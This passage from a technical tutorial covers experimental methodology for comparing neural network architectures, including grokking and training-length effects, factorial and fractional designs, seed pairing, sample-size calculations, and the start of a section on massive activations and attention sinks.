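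Later work found that training length is only part of the explanation. The earlier studies had trained networks to predict just the question, while Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every token, including the original sentence. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives, using five seeds for each and the same number of steps for all objectives within a task. Only training to predict every token led to the hierarchical rule on all the tasks, with an average of about 75% on English questions. Networks trained to predict only the question still failed after 300,000 steps, so longer training alone would probably not have changed the earlier results. Stopping early still matters when networks are trained to predict every token, since Murty and colleagues compared early and late checkpoints of the same runs.

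The training objective also affected conclusions about recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2020 that these networks need a built-in tree structure to learn the hierarchical rule reliably. But Ahuja and colleagues found that an ordinary gated recurrent network learned the rule for questions when trained to predict every token.

They also examined a transformer partway through training, at step 15,000, when it scored 30% on the test. By removing selected attention heads, they found one subnetwork that scored 100% and another that scored 0%. A subnetwork for the linear rule appeared at around step 6,000, and one for the hierarchical rule at around step 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. Both remained for most of training. The late rise in accuracy therefore reflects a change in which rule dominates, long after the network has learned both.

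The result also depends on the data and the seed. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained networks with 50 different seeds on each of several datasets. The standard data for question formation includes sentences to copy, some of which have a clause between the subject and its verb. When the data had no copied sentences of this kind, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule.

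With mixed data, some runs never settled. Their accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences stayed perfect, but their accuracy on the test swung up and down throughout training, so the conclusion drawn from such a run depends on when the experimenter stops it. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in test accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The stable runs all ended near 0% or near 100%, so an average of 75% across runs may not match the accuracy of any single network.

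### A recurrent memory that learns sooner

The learning-rate schedule can mislead in a similar way. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, July 2026) examines a change to the mLSTM, a recurrent network whose state is a matrix. The mLSTM stores and retrieves key-value pairs much as Koren and colleagues' simplified Mamba does. On a version of associative recall in which 80% of the tokens are noise, a few directions soon dominate the matrix. The change makes the strengths of the directions more equal each time the network reads from the matrix. A blog post by Tambde had reported that this greatly improves recall.

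Aquino-Michaels trained networks of about 78,000 parameters for 2,000 steps. A typical run stays at about 3% accuracy for hundreds or thousands of steps, then jumps to above 90%. Networks with the ordinary read solved the task with 3 of 16 seeds and those with the modified read with 9, roughly matching the results in the blog post.

The learning rate in these runs followed a cosine curve:

η(t) = η_max × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

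T is the length of the learning-rate schedule in steps. At step 1,500, the learning rate is 15% of its peak with T = 2,000 and 69% with T = 4,000. Doubling T while still stopping at step 2,000 raised the number of seeds solved under the ordinary read from 3 to 11, so the short schedule had been suppressing late jumps as well as ending training before others could happen.

| Schedule | Stopped at step | Ordinary read | Modified read |
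|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, T = 2,000 | 2,000 | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Constant rate | 2,000 | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Cosine, T = 4,000 | 2,000 | 11 of 16 | – |
| Cosine, T = 4,000 | 4,000 | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Changing the schedule can therefore produce an improvement as large as the one originally credited to the modified read. The modified read still does better under each schedule. With T = 4,000, its median jump came at step 1,200, compared with step 1,600 for the ordinary read. A log-rank test, which compares two entire Kaplan–Meier curves, gave p = 0.031.

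The modified read's advantage also depends on whether the experimenter matches the number of steps or the training time. Each step with the modified read takes about six times as long, so 2,000 of them take about as long as 12,000 steps with the ordinary read. When trained for 12,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the ordinary read solved 14 of 16 seeds.

To see how the effect varies, Aquino-Michaels trained 144 networks for 3,000 steps each, covering every combination of three constant learning rates, three vocabulary sizes, two reads and eight seeds. The modified read multiplied the hazard of a jump by 6.4 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 11.7). Larger vocabularies made the task harder but had no detectable effect on this ratio, though the data are consistent with a threefold change. In an earlier analysis of runs with cosine schedules, the ratio had appeared to grow with difficulty.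 This pattern disappeared at constant learning rates, so Aquino-Michaels attributes it to how the schedule censored the runs.

At the highest learning rate, many networks collapsed to below-chance accuracy, including 19 of the 24 with the ordinary read. The analysis censors these runs at the point of collapse, so the ratio of 6.4 describes networks that are still training normally and does not include any benefit from preventing collapse.

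A comparison at a fixed stopping point can also miss a large hazard ratio. With the largest vocabulary, the original schedule and a batch size of 16, every version of the network stayed at chance, so comparing them would have shown no effect. With a batch size of 64, the network solved the task on 1 of 8 seeds with the ordinary read and on 5 of 8 with the modified read.

The modification is unnecessary once training has succeeded. Aquino-Michaels waited until a network had jumped, then gradually replaced the modified read with the ordinary one. Thirteen of 16 seeds solved the task, and all thirteen ended as ordinary mLSTMs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Adding the modified read after training rescued none of the twelve failed networks that were at chance. So the ordinary architecture can represent a nearly perfect solution, and the modified read makes training more likely to find it.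 Here the modification is more like part of the training recipe than a property of the final architecture.

The failed networks had still learned something. A linear decoder recovered about 52% of the values from their memory matrices when given the right keys, but only about 5% when given wrong ones. It recovered 88% in solved networks that used the ordinary read and 98% in those that used the modified read. The two kinds of solution may therefore differ in how cleanly they store the pairs, although only three solved networks used the ordinary read.

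### Mechanisms that fade with longer training

A network can lose a mechanism it has learned, so longer training is not always safer. Chan and colleagues stopped their image-labelling experiments at 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving under the conditions that most favoured it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps in the same setting. In-context learning peaked and then faded, while the training loss continued to fall. The networks increasingly relied on labels stored in their weights. The researchers used only two seeds, but saw the same pattern in both and across several datasets.

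Wider transformers reached a higher peak of in-context learning and lost it more slowly, while depth had no consistent effect. A comparison at one late training step could therefore find in-context learning in a wide network but not in a narrow one that had learned it and then lost it. Moderate L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, prevented the decline for as long as the researchers trained, so using different penalties for the two networks would also confound the comparison.

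A later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), shows what replaces in-context learning in two-layer transformers without MLPs. By the end of training, the networks used labels they had memorized, but only if the right label appeared somewhere in the input. During the switch, the first-layer attention heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current one instead. The second-layer heads, which had served as induction heads, hardly changed, so a researcher who examined only that layer would have missed the change of mechanism.

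In-context learning does not fade in every setting. It persisted in the 2025 study when the image to be labelled was identical to one in the input. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which it had not completely disappeared after millions of steps, and suggests that its persistence depends on how hard each strategy is to learn. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that it fades when the training data contain a moderate variety of tasks, but often persists when the variety is high.

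Language models can lose grammatical rules in the same way. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a small transformer on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". It scored 94% on such tests by step 925 but close to zero by step 3,500, and the loss did not reflect the drop. The model's preference for "he", the more common pronoun in the data, had outweighed the rule. The reversal came before the learning rate began to decline, so the schedule did not cause it.

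The same rule appeared early in every public model that Li and Sreedhar tested. In the Pythia family, the smallest models later lost it most completely, while models with 410 million parameters or more kept it. Someone who looked only at the final checkpoints might wrongly conclude that small models cannot learn the rule.

### Choosing stopping points and comparing trajectories

Before the main runs, the experimenter should define the event, such as the first checkpoint with test accuracy above 95%, and decide how often to measure it. A claim about a mechanism needs a separate test of that mechanism. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to combine two facts, as in finding the birth year of someone's wife. With one kind of extra training data, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the networks did not reach their answers through the expected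 intermediate step of identifying the wife.

Researchers should use pilot runs of the slower architecture to find when the event usually occurs, then train both architectures well past that step. They should not decide when to end a run based on accuracy on data that cannot distinguish the mechanisms. If the event does not occur in any pilot run, the budget has to limit the length of training, and any negative conclusion applies only up to the last step trained.

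A constant learning rate makes it easier to compare stopping points, because every checkpoint of a long run is also the end of a valid shorter run. If the learning rate declines until the end of training, each training length needs separate runs. Repeating the comparison under at least one other schedule is worthwhile, because a single change of schedule let the ordinary mLSTM solve the task on eight more seeds.

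Experimenters should compare whole training trajectories in more than one way. Comparing networks at the same step shows what each architecture has learned after equal training. Comparing them at the same event, such as grokking, removes some of the difference in speed, but their internal structure may still be changing. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of embeddings, roughly the number of dimensions they use, in networks trained on modular arithmetic. In MLPs, the rank at grokking was three to five times its final value. In a transformer, 87% of this compression had happened by the time of grokking, but adding layer normalization reduced that share to 25%. Two architectures can therefore differ at grokking because one compresses later, even if they end up alike. To compare final mechanisms, the experimenter should train both networks until the measurement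 stops changing in each.

Runs should also continue after the event being measured. In Hampton and colleagues' two-layer networks, all 25 runs of both the baseline and the configuration designed to speed up grokking passed 95% accuracy. The faster configuration took about 1,600 steps on average, compared with 18,400 for the baseline, and only 7 of its runs later fell back to 95% or below, compared with 22. But 20 of its runs ended above 95%, compared with 23 for the baseline. Which configuration looks better depends on whether the outcome is the first crossing, any later drop or the final accuracy, so a paper should report all three.

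*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) sets a good example by reporting discarded runs: of 1,000 runs on one task, 105 met its criteria. Collapsed runs need a separate count because they ended for a different reason from runs that reached the step limit. A Kaplan–Meier curve for each architecture shows when the events occurred, and a hazard ratio with its confidence interval summarizes the difference between architectures if the ratio stays roughly constant over training. If the curves cross, a single ratio would hide the change in their order.

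When no run of an architecture reaches the event, the number of seeds limits what one can conclude. If each run has probability *p* of reaching it in time, all *n* runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight failures in eight runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, and sixteen failures in sixteen runs with a rate as high as 17%. Such a result supports a statement like "none of eight networks had learned M by step 50,000", which is much weaker than saying that the architecture doesn't learn M.

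## Factorial and blocked designs for training runs

Learning rate, weight decay and training length can each create or hide a difference between architectures, and they can change one another's effects. An experimenter can detect this only if they train networks with the right combinations of settings. In experimental design, a variable the experimenter sets is called a factor, its values are levels, and one combination of levels is a cell. R. A. Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) set out the basic methods, largely for farming trials, and they need little adapting for neural networks.

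### What changing one factor at a time misses

Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how strongly a network relies on mechanism M. Here are invented averages for two architectures, two optimizers and two strengths of weight decay, with the same number of seeds in every cell.

| | MLP | Transformer | Transformer − MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, weak decay | 48 | 42 | −6 |
| SGD, strong decay | 50 | 48 | −2 |
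| AdamW, weak decay | 28 | 50 | +22 |
| AdamW, strong decay | 54 | 80 | +26 |

An experimenter who starts from the MLP with SGD and weak decay and changes one factor at a time trains only four of these cells. Switching to the transformer lowers the score by 6, switching to AdamW lowers it by 20, and switching to strong decay raises it by 2. Adding these changes to the starting score of 48 gives a predicted score of 24 for a transformer trained with AdamW and strong decay, but the true score is 80. The experimenter would report that M is slightly weaker in transformers and would never train the cell where M is strongest.

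This plan also makes poor use of the runs. With 16 runs divided evenly among those four cells, the estimate of each effect is the difference between two averages of four runs. Dividing the same 16 runs evenly among all eight cells halves the variance of each estimate, because every run contributes to every effect and each average includes eight runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced four modern components of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much compute each modern component saves. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 3.55, but when they replaced all four components at once, the factor was only 1.33. They suggest that an old component may do worse in an otherwise modern network than it did in its original network. The comparison probably exaggerates the shortfall, because the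 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training curves give 2.7 for the joint change.

### Main effects and interactions

A full factorial design trains networks at every combination of settings, here 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of architecture, optimizer, and weight decay. The main effect of a factor is the average score at one level minus the average at the other, across all settings of the other factors. The transformers average 55 and the MLPs 45, so the main effect of architecture is +10. The average is 6 higher with AdamW than with SGD, and 16 higher with strong decay than with weak decay.

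The interaction between architecture and optimizer compares the gap between architectures under each optimizer. The gap averages +24 with AdamW and −4 with SGD. By convention the interaction is half the difference:

[24 − (−4)] / 2 = 14

The same calculation gives 12 for the optimizer-by-decay interaction and 2 for the architecture-by-decay interaction. The three-way interaction is zero because the architecture-by-optimizer interaction is 14 at both decay strengths.

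The interaction of 14 is larger than the architecture's main effect of 10, so the main effect is a poor summary. It averages the gap between architectures across recipes, weighting each equally, and no recipe in the table produces a gap of 10. A careful report would say that transformers rely on M much more than MLPs when both train with AdamW, and slightly less when both train with SGD. Strong weight decay changes the gap by only 4 points under either optimizer, so its effect on the gap is simpler to describe.

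The general model behind these calculations is

y = μ + architecture + recipe + interaction + block + error

where *y* is the result of one run and μ is the overall average. Each other term is a deviation from what the earlier terms predict. In the example μ is 50. Transformers are 5 above it, and networks trained with AdamW and strong decay average 67, which is 17 above it. Those three numbers predict 72 for the transformer trained that way, so the remaining 8 points are interaction. The block term covers conditions that a group of runs share, such as a data split. The error is the variation between seeds in the same cell, and estimating it separately from the interactions requires at least two seeds in some cells.

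### Training only half of the cells

If the budget covers only four of the eight cells, the experimenter can still keep every factor balanced.

| Architecture | Optimizer | Decay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | SGD | strong | 50 |
| MLP | AdamW | weak | 28 |
| Transformer | SGD | weak | 42 |
| Transformer | AdamW | strong | 80 |

This comparison overstates the effect of architecture, even though each architecture gets each optimizer once and each decay strength once. The transformers now average 61 and the MLPs 39, a gap of 22, while the main effect of architecture is 10. The extra 12 comes from the optimizer-by-decay interaction. AdamW does especially well with strong decay, and only the transformer got this combination.

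If the levels are coded as +1 for transformer, AdamW and strong decay, and −1 for their alternatives, the architecture code in every row of the table equals the product of the optimizer and decay codes. The effect of architecture is therefore aliased with the interaction between optimizer and decay, meaning that extra seeds in these four cells cannot separate the two. The four missing cells give a gap of 10 − 12 = −2, and averaging the gaps from the two halves recovers the architecture effect of 10. An experimenter can therefore train one half first and add the other if the result matters.

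A half fraction like this is acceptable if there is good reason to think the optimizer-by-decay interaction is small compared with the architecture effect. Here there is reason to think it isn't, because the same λ acts very differently under SGD and AdamW. The design can still serve as a first look if later runs check its results.

Aliasing is less of a problem with more factors. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested four changes to a small language model's architecture and a change of optimizer from AdamW to Muon, training 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. In this half fraction, each main effect is aliased only with the interaction among the other four factors, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. Box and Hunter (1961) classed such designs as resolution V.

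One of Sengupta's changes replaced six of the eight attention layers with recurrent layers. On average this lowered the loss by 0.037, but the interaction with Muon was 0.012 in the opposite direction. The recurrent layers therefore lowered the loss by about 0.049 under the AdamW recipe and 0.024 under the Muon recipe. The result held with the second seed, but it still depends on assuming that the three-way interaction aliased with it is negligible, an assumption that cannot be tested by running more seeds. Sengupta also chose one peak learning rate for each optimizer rather than tuning it for each architecture, so the interaction may partly reflect how well each rate suited the recurrent layers.

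Another change added a gate to the attention layers. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model, but it had no detectable effect when the results were averaged over combinations of the other changes. Testing one factor at a time would therefore have made the gate look useful. Sengupta had also narrowed the feed-forward layers to offset the gate's added parameters, so even the factorial design measures the combined effect of the gate and the narrowing.

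Smaller fractions alias more effects, and their properties are easy to get wrong. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes an eight-run design for testing how five image properties affect a vision model. The design sets the fourth factor to the product of the first two and the fifth to the product of the first and third. The paper labels this resolution IV, which would mean that no main effect is aliased with a two-way interaction. But the fourth factor is aliased with the interaction between the first two, so the design is only resolution III. The mistake did little harm because the experiments used a large balanced set of images instead of the eight-run design.

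### Nested factors

In a factorial design, each level must mean the same thing wherever it appears. Weight decay often breaks this rule. In the sweeps by Manir and Rupa, λ is nested in the optimizer because no value of λ appears under both SGD and AdamW. One can study λ's effect on training under each optimizer separately, but an optimizer-by-λ interaction has no meaning without shared levels.

One remedy is to cross the optimizer with a quantity whose effect is more comparable across optimizers, such as the product of learning rate and weight decay (λ). Sengupta kept this product at 0.0002 for the main weight matrices, which gives λ = 0.1 at AdamW's learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 0.0125 at Muon's 0.016. Another remedy is to find the best λ for each optimizer and use one quarter, one and four times that value as the levels. With the first, weight decay shrinks the weights by the same fraction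 per step for each optimizer, while the second compares the optimizers at the same relative distances from their own best λ. The two can give different interactions.

An experiment that runs each optimizer with only one group of settings can't separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of its settings. *An Analysis of Optimizer Choice on Energy Efficiency and Performance* (2025) reports a factorial design of three datasets, eight optimizers and 15 seeds, for a total of 360 runs. SGD ran with a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, while AdamW ran with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The design properly crosses dataset with optimizer, but it compares eight combinations of optimizer and settings, not the optimizers alone.

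Some settings exist in only one architecture, such as the number of attention heads in a transformer. If an experimenter trains transformers with 2, 4 and 8 heads alongside an MLP, the number of heads is nested in architecture. The experimenter can test whether the three transformers differ among themselves and whether the MLP falls outside their range. If the comparison uses only the best of the three transformers, the MLP needs a search of similar size over its own settings, such as depth. Without that search, the comparison should use the transformers' average over head counts.

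### Blocks

A block is a group of runs that share a source of variation the experimenter isn't interested in. If every architecture appears equally often in each block, anything that raises or lowers the whole block's results cancels out of the comparison. Runs that share the same split between training and test data form a natural block. Manir and Rupa used one split for all their runs, which is fair to both architectures but leaves open whether the result holds on other splits. Training both architectures on each of five splits would take the same number of runs and also show how much the gap between the architectures varies from split to split.

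Code version deserves the same care, because a bug can affect one architecture and not another. During development, Sengupta found that a GPU routine leaked the next token to the network, but only at one width. Models of that width reached impossibly low losses, and tests at smaller widths had not revealed the bug. If a fix arrives halfway through an experiment, it is safest to retrain every model, as Sengupta did for the final results. If that would take too much compute, every architecture should at least be trained on each version of the code.

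Hardware matters less than seeds when the type of machine stays the same. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only rounding differences between GPU runs remained. The final weights differed by 5–6% of their size, but the standard deviation of the image-quality score was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seeds varied too. Results may differ more between types of hardware. An experimenter can run both architectures on each type without adding any runs, and should randomize the order of runs within each block so that a gradual change in the machines doesn't favour one architecture.

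Sometimes a block cannot hold every cell. For example, two computing clusters might each have room for only four of the eight cells in the 2×2×2 design. If one cluster runs the four cells in the half-fraction table and the other runs the remaining four, a constant difference between clusters does not bias the estimates of the three main effects or the two-way interactions. Only the three-way interaction cannot be estimated, because it is aliased with the cluster. Running all the transformers on one cluster and all the MLPs on the other would instead alias the architecture effect with the cluster.

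### When sharing a seed helps

A seed can also serve as a block. If both architectures train with each of *n* seeds, and the analysis uses the difference within each pair, the variance of the average difference is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations between runs and ρ is the correlation between the two architectures' results across seeds. Sharing seeds helps only if ρ is positive. If both standard deviations are equal, *n* pairs are worth n/(1 − ρ) independent pairs, so a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth ten times as many. If ρ is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

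Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 for same-seed runs of an economic simulator with and without a basic income. The two versions were otherwise the same, and each seed seems to have led both towards the same kind of tax policy. Correlations this high are unlikely between different architectures. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained an LSTM and an MLP to find an object in a small grid world, using 30 shared seeds. Success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP. If the runs were independent, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the confidence interval for the average paired difference implies almost exactly the same figure. The correlation was therefore close to zero, so pairing the seeds did not reduce the variance.

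Using the same seed for different architectures does not give them matching initial weights. The seed produces the same stream of random numbers, but those numbers are assigned to different parts of each network. A number used for an attention weight in a transformer may be used for a hidden-layer weight in an MLP. An experimenter can copy weights that correspond, such as token embeddings of equal size, but the rest remain unrelated.

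Any two architectures can share the same data order if they train on the same examples with the same batch size. The benefit depends on how much of the variation comes from data order alone. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the loss across five runs per condition for a language model with 300 million parameters. It was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied and 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, so fixing the data order removed just 14% of the variance. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores for models with 1.3 billion parameters also varied substantially between seeds, even with a fixed data order.

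Initial weights and data order also interact, so sharing only one of them between runs has limited benefit. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, took ten pretraining runs of a small transformer and combined every run's initial weights with every run's data order. They then fine-tuned all 100 networks on a new task. The best of the original ten scored 0.41, but its initial weights averaged 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other initial weights. The grid had one run per combination, so it doesn't measure the interaction precisely, but no data order was good for every set of initial weights. Aquino-Michaels reports a similar interaction in the recurrent network with a modified read.

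Sharing randomness between runs may help more with image generators, because their training adds fresh random noise at every step, and two architectures can share that noise as well as the data order. In the experiments of Dufour and colleagues, fixing both reduced the standard deviation of the quality score from 0.438 to 0.294, a 55% drop in variance. A comparison of two architectures would get the full benefit only if both responded to the noise and data order in the same way.

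Sharing is best suited to comparisons of recipes within one architecture, because the initial weights can be identical too. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) compares optimizers and equivalent forms of a transformer in paired runs that share the initialization, the data order and the dropout masks (the random choices of which activations to switch off during training). Aquino-Michaels also used the same seeds for the short and long learning-rate schedules. Eight of 16 seeds changed from failure to success under the longer schedule, and none changed from success to failure. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

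Before sharing seeds, the experimenter should check what the seed controls. The three seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) controlled initialization and dropout but not data shuffling, so every run saw the same batches in the same order. The published standard deviations therefore leave out variation from data order.

### The training run is the unit

A GPT-2 model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 attention heads. If an experimenter trains one such model with each of two recipes and finds that 60 heads in the first and 30 in the second have some property, a standard test on 144 heads per group would show a highly significant difference. But all the heads in a model share the same initial weights, data order and training history, and each adapted to the others, so the experiment has only one independent observation per recipe. Neurons in one network, checkpoints from one run and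 repeated tests of one network are not independent observations either.

Repeated measurements within a run still help, but less than new runs do. If each of *m* runs supplies *k* measurements, the effective number of independent measurements is

mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where *r* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between runs. Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 43 pretrained networks ten times and found *r* = 0.74. By this formula, the 430 fine-tuned networks are worth about 56 independent ones. If attention heads within a model were equally correlated, 144 of them would be worth about 1.4.

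The simplest correct analysis calculates one number per run, such as the share of heads with the property, and compares those numbers between architectures. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) measures how similar heads are between runs that differ in seed, for 26 architectures, with a second set of models trained with AdamW instead of Adam. Crossing architecture with optimizer is good practice, but the number of runs, not the much larger number of heads, limits what the study can establish about either factor. Its 12-layer models were also trained on a different, larger dataset than its 2-, 4- and 8-layer models, so depth and data change together between 8 and 12 layers.

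### How many seeds

For two independent groups of *n* runs each, the number needed to detect a true gap δ at the usual 5% level with 80% power, meaning in 80% of experiments, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / δ²

For Manir and Rupa's 24,000-step gap in grokking delay, with standard deviations of 6,419 steps for the MLP and 38,745 for the transformer, this gives

n = 7.85 × (6,419² + 38,745²) / 24,000² ≈ 21

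With the five seeds actually run per architecture, the same approximation gives a power below 30%. Detecting a gap half as large would take 84 seeds per architecture, four times the 21 needed for the full gap.

The transformer accounts for 97% of the variance in this sum, so running both architectures equally often is inefficient. For a given precision, the total number of runs is smallest when each architecture's share is proportional to its standard deviation. Here, 24 transformers and 4 MLPs would give the same precision as 21 of each, with 28 runs instead of 42. But four runs are too few to confirm that the MLP's spread is small, so 23 transformers and 8 MLPs would be safer and would take only three more runs.

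The figure of 21 is very uncertain because it rests on a standard deviation estimated from five runs. If the delays follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the transformer's standard deviation runs from about 23,000 to 111,000 steps, which puts the required number of seeds between 8 and about 170 per architecture. It is better to start with this calculation and update it after ten or so runs, using only the spread of the delays, not the size of the gap, to decide whether to continue.

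Interactions take more runs to detect than main effects. If the spread is the same in every cell, finding that the gap between architectures is 24,000 steps larger under one optimizer than under another takes four times as many total runs as finding an average gap of 24,000 steps. A study with barely enough seeds to detect the main effect therefore provides little evidence about whether that effect depends on the training recipe, and it should report a confidence interval for any non-significant interaction.

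The choice of outcome can matter as much as the number of runs. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, detecting a 10-point gap takes 11 paired seeds when the outcome is final success, but 93 when it is the share of networks that "acquired" the task, defined as passing a threshold twice in a row. Much of the difference comes from noise in the test. When Reveron-Fonseca retested 30 saved LSTMs, the yes-or-no verdict changed for 8 of them. Testing every network three times would reduce the 93 seeds to 46, but the 11 only to 9, because most of the variation in final success comes from training. Claims about a mechanism are often yes-or-no verdicts like this, and a continuous score usually needs fewer runs.

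### Skewed outcomes and failed runs

These formulas work best when results scatter evenly around their average, which grokking times don't do. Four of Manir and Rupa's five two-layer MLPs grokked, with delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth never did. The mean of the four delays is 72,000 steps, which is more than twice as long as three of them and leaves out the failed run. If the failed run counts as the slowest, the median of all five is 32,000 steps, however long that run would have taken to grok.

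Logarithms often help because they turn ratios into differences and keep one slow run from dominating. They can also change which interactions appear. Suppose an MLP and a transformer take 10,000 and 20,000 steps with strong decay, and 100,000 and 200,000 with weak decay. The gap between architectures grows from 10,000 to 100,000 steps, which is a large interaction. On a log scale there is no interaction, because the transformer takes twice as long in both cases. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that an architecture effect depends on the recipe has to specify the scale. An interaction that reverses the ranking, as between SGD and AdamW in the invented example, remains under any such change of scale.

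Failed runs have no time to record on either scale. Dropping them also unbalances the design, because they tend to cluster in particular cells, and the main effects are then no longer independent of one another. It is safer to compare the share of successful runs across all cells first, then analyse the times as censored data. If a run crashed because a machine failed, the experimenter can instead repeat it with the same seed.

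### Screening and small proxies

A full design soon needs too many training runs as factors are added, since ten factors at two levels have 1,024 cells. A screening design uses a small fraction of the cells to find the few factors that matter, and a second experiment then tests every combination of those factors with new seeds. Eight runs can cover up to seven factors if the experimenter accepts that every main effect is aliased with two-way interactions. If the study is about architecture, the main effect of architecture should not be aliased in this way.

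Very small screening experiments have little power to detect effects. *Six Sigma For Neural Networks* (2025) tested eight settings in 12 runs, which left three degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for estimating the noise. With only three, an effect has to be about 3.2 times its standard error to reach the 5% level, compared with about 2 times in a large experiment. None of the settings reached that level, though the learning rate came close in one version. It would be a mistake to drop a factor from later experiments because it missed the 5% level in a screen this small.

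Repeating some cells is worth the extra runs even in a screen. With only one seed per cell, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming most were zero. Many effects were real, so the estimate was about six times too high, and only three of the five changes stood out from it. With a second seed, Sengupta could estimate the noise directly, and a fourth change and several interactions became clear.

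The other way to save money is to screen with smaller networks or shorter runs. This assumes that the effects are similar at full size, which is true more often for some factors than others. Gundlach and colleagues found that the four modern transformer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they trained, but the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one. Screening at small scale would have estimated the components' effects fairly well but badly underestimated the effect of changing the architecture.

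Batch size can cause similar trouble, because a proxy often uses smaller batches to fit on a cheaper GPU. In Aquino-Michaels's experiments with the ordinary mLSTM, the best learning rate was 0.001 with batches of 16 or fewer and 0.003 with batches of 32 or 64. A recipe screened at one batch size may therefore work poorly at another. Researchers can address this by making size a factor. They can train a few of the most informative cells at two sizes and check that the gap between architectures stays the same before relying on the smaller one.

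## Architecture and optimizer as joint causes of very large activations

In most large transformers, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. Some researchers attribute them to the architecture and others to the optimizer, usually Adam. The cause matters in practice because companies store models in low-precision numbers to save memory, and a format that must cover a few huge values leaves little precision for the rest. Several groups have varied both the architecture and the optimizer, so their experiments can show how the two causes interact in real language models.

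### Why no coordinate should be special

The residual stream is the running sum of component outputs that represents each token, and each entry in it is called a coordinate or channel. A component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix W_in, and writes to it by adding its own result multiplied by a matrix W_out.

Suppose someone rotates the stream with a matrix R, which turns vectors without changing their length, and adjusts the weights to match. W_out becomes R W_out and W_in becomes W_in Rᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity,

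(W_in Rᵀ)(R W_out) = W_in W_out

and the network computes the same function as before, although each coordinate now holds a mixture of the old ones. Nothing in the function requires a piece of information to sit in one particular coordinate, so a strong feature should spread over all of them. If the coordinates turn out to matter anyway, the network has a privileged basis.

The argument is exact only if the normalization layers, which rescale the stream before it enters each component, treat all coordinates alike. Standard LayerNorm doesn't quite do this, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each one by its own learned gain.

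### Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier feature is a coordinate that is much larger than the others in its layer across many tokens, such as one that is about 20 at every token while the others stay near 1. A massive activation is a single extreme value at one token and one coordinate, such as a value of 3,000 at the first token in a coordinate that is near 1 at every other token. A common threshold for a massive activation is an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) traces this threshold to a 2024 paper.

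An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers and finds sinks in transformers that process text, images or both. One widely discussed explanation is that softmax, the function that turns match scores into attention weights, makes the weights sum to 1, so an attention head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In a language model, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

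Very large activations and attention sinks often occur together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama 2 7B. An early feed-forward block (the transformer's MLP) adds huge values to a few coordinates of the first token's vector, and the residual stream carries them through the middle layers until a late block cancels them. In those middle layers, normalization divides the vector by its length, which leaves the other coordinates close to zero. The normalized vector is therefore nearly the same whatever the first token was, and attention heads can learn to send it the attention they don't need elsewhere.

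### Ruling out normalization and rounding errors

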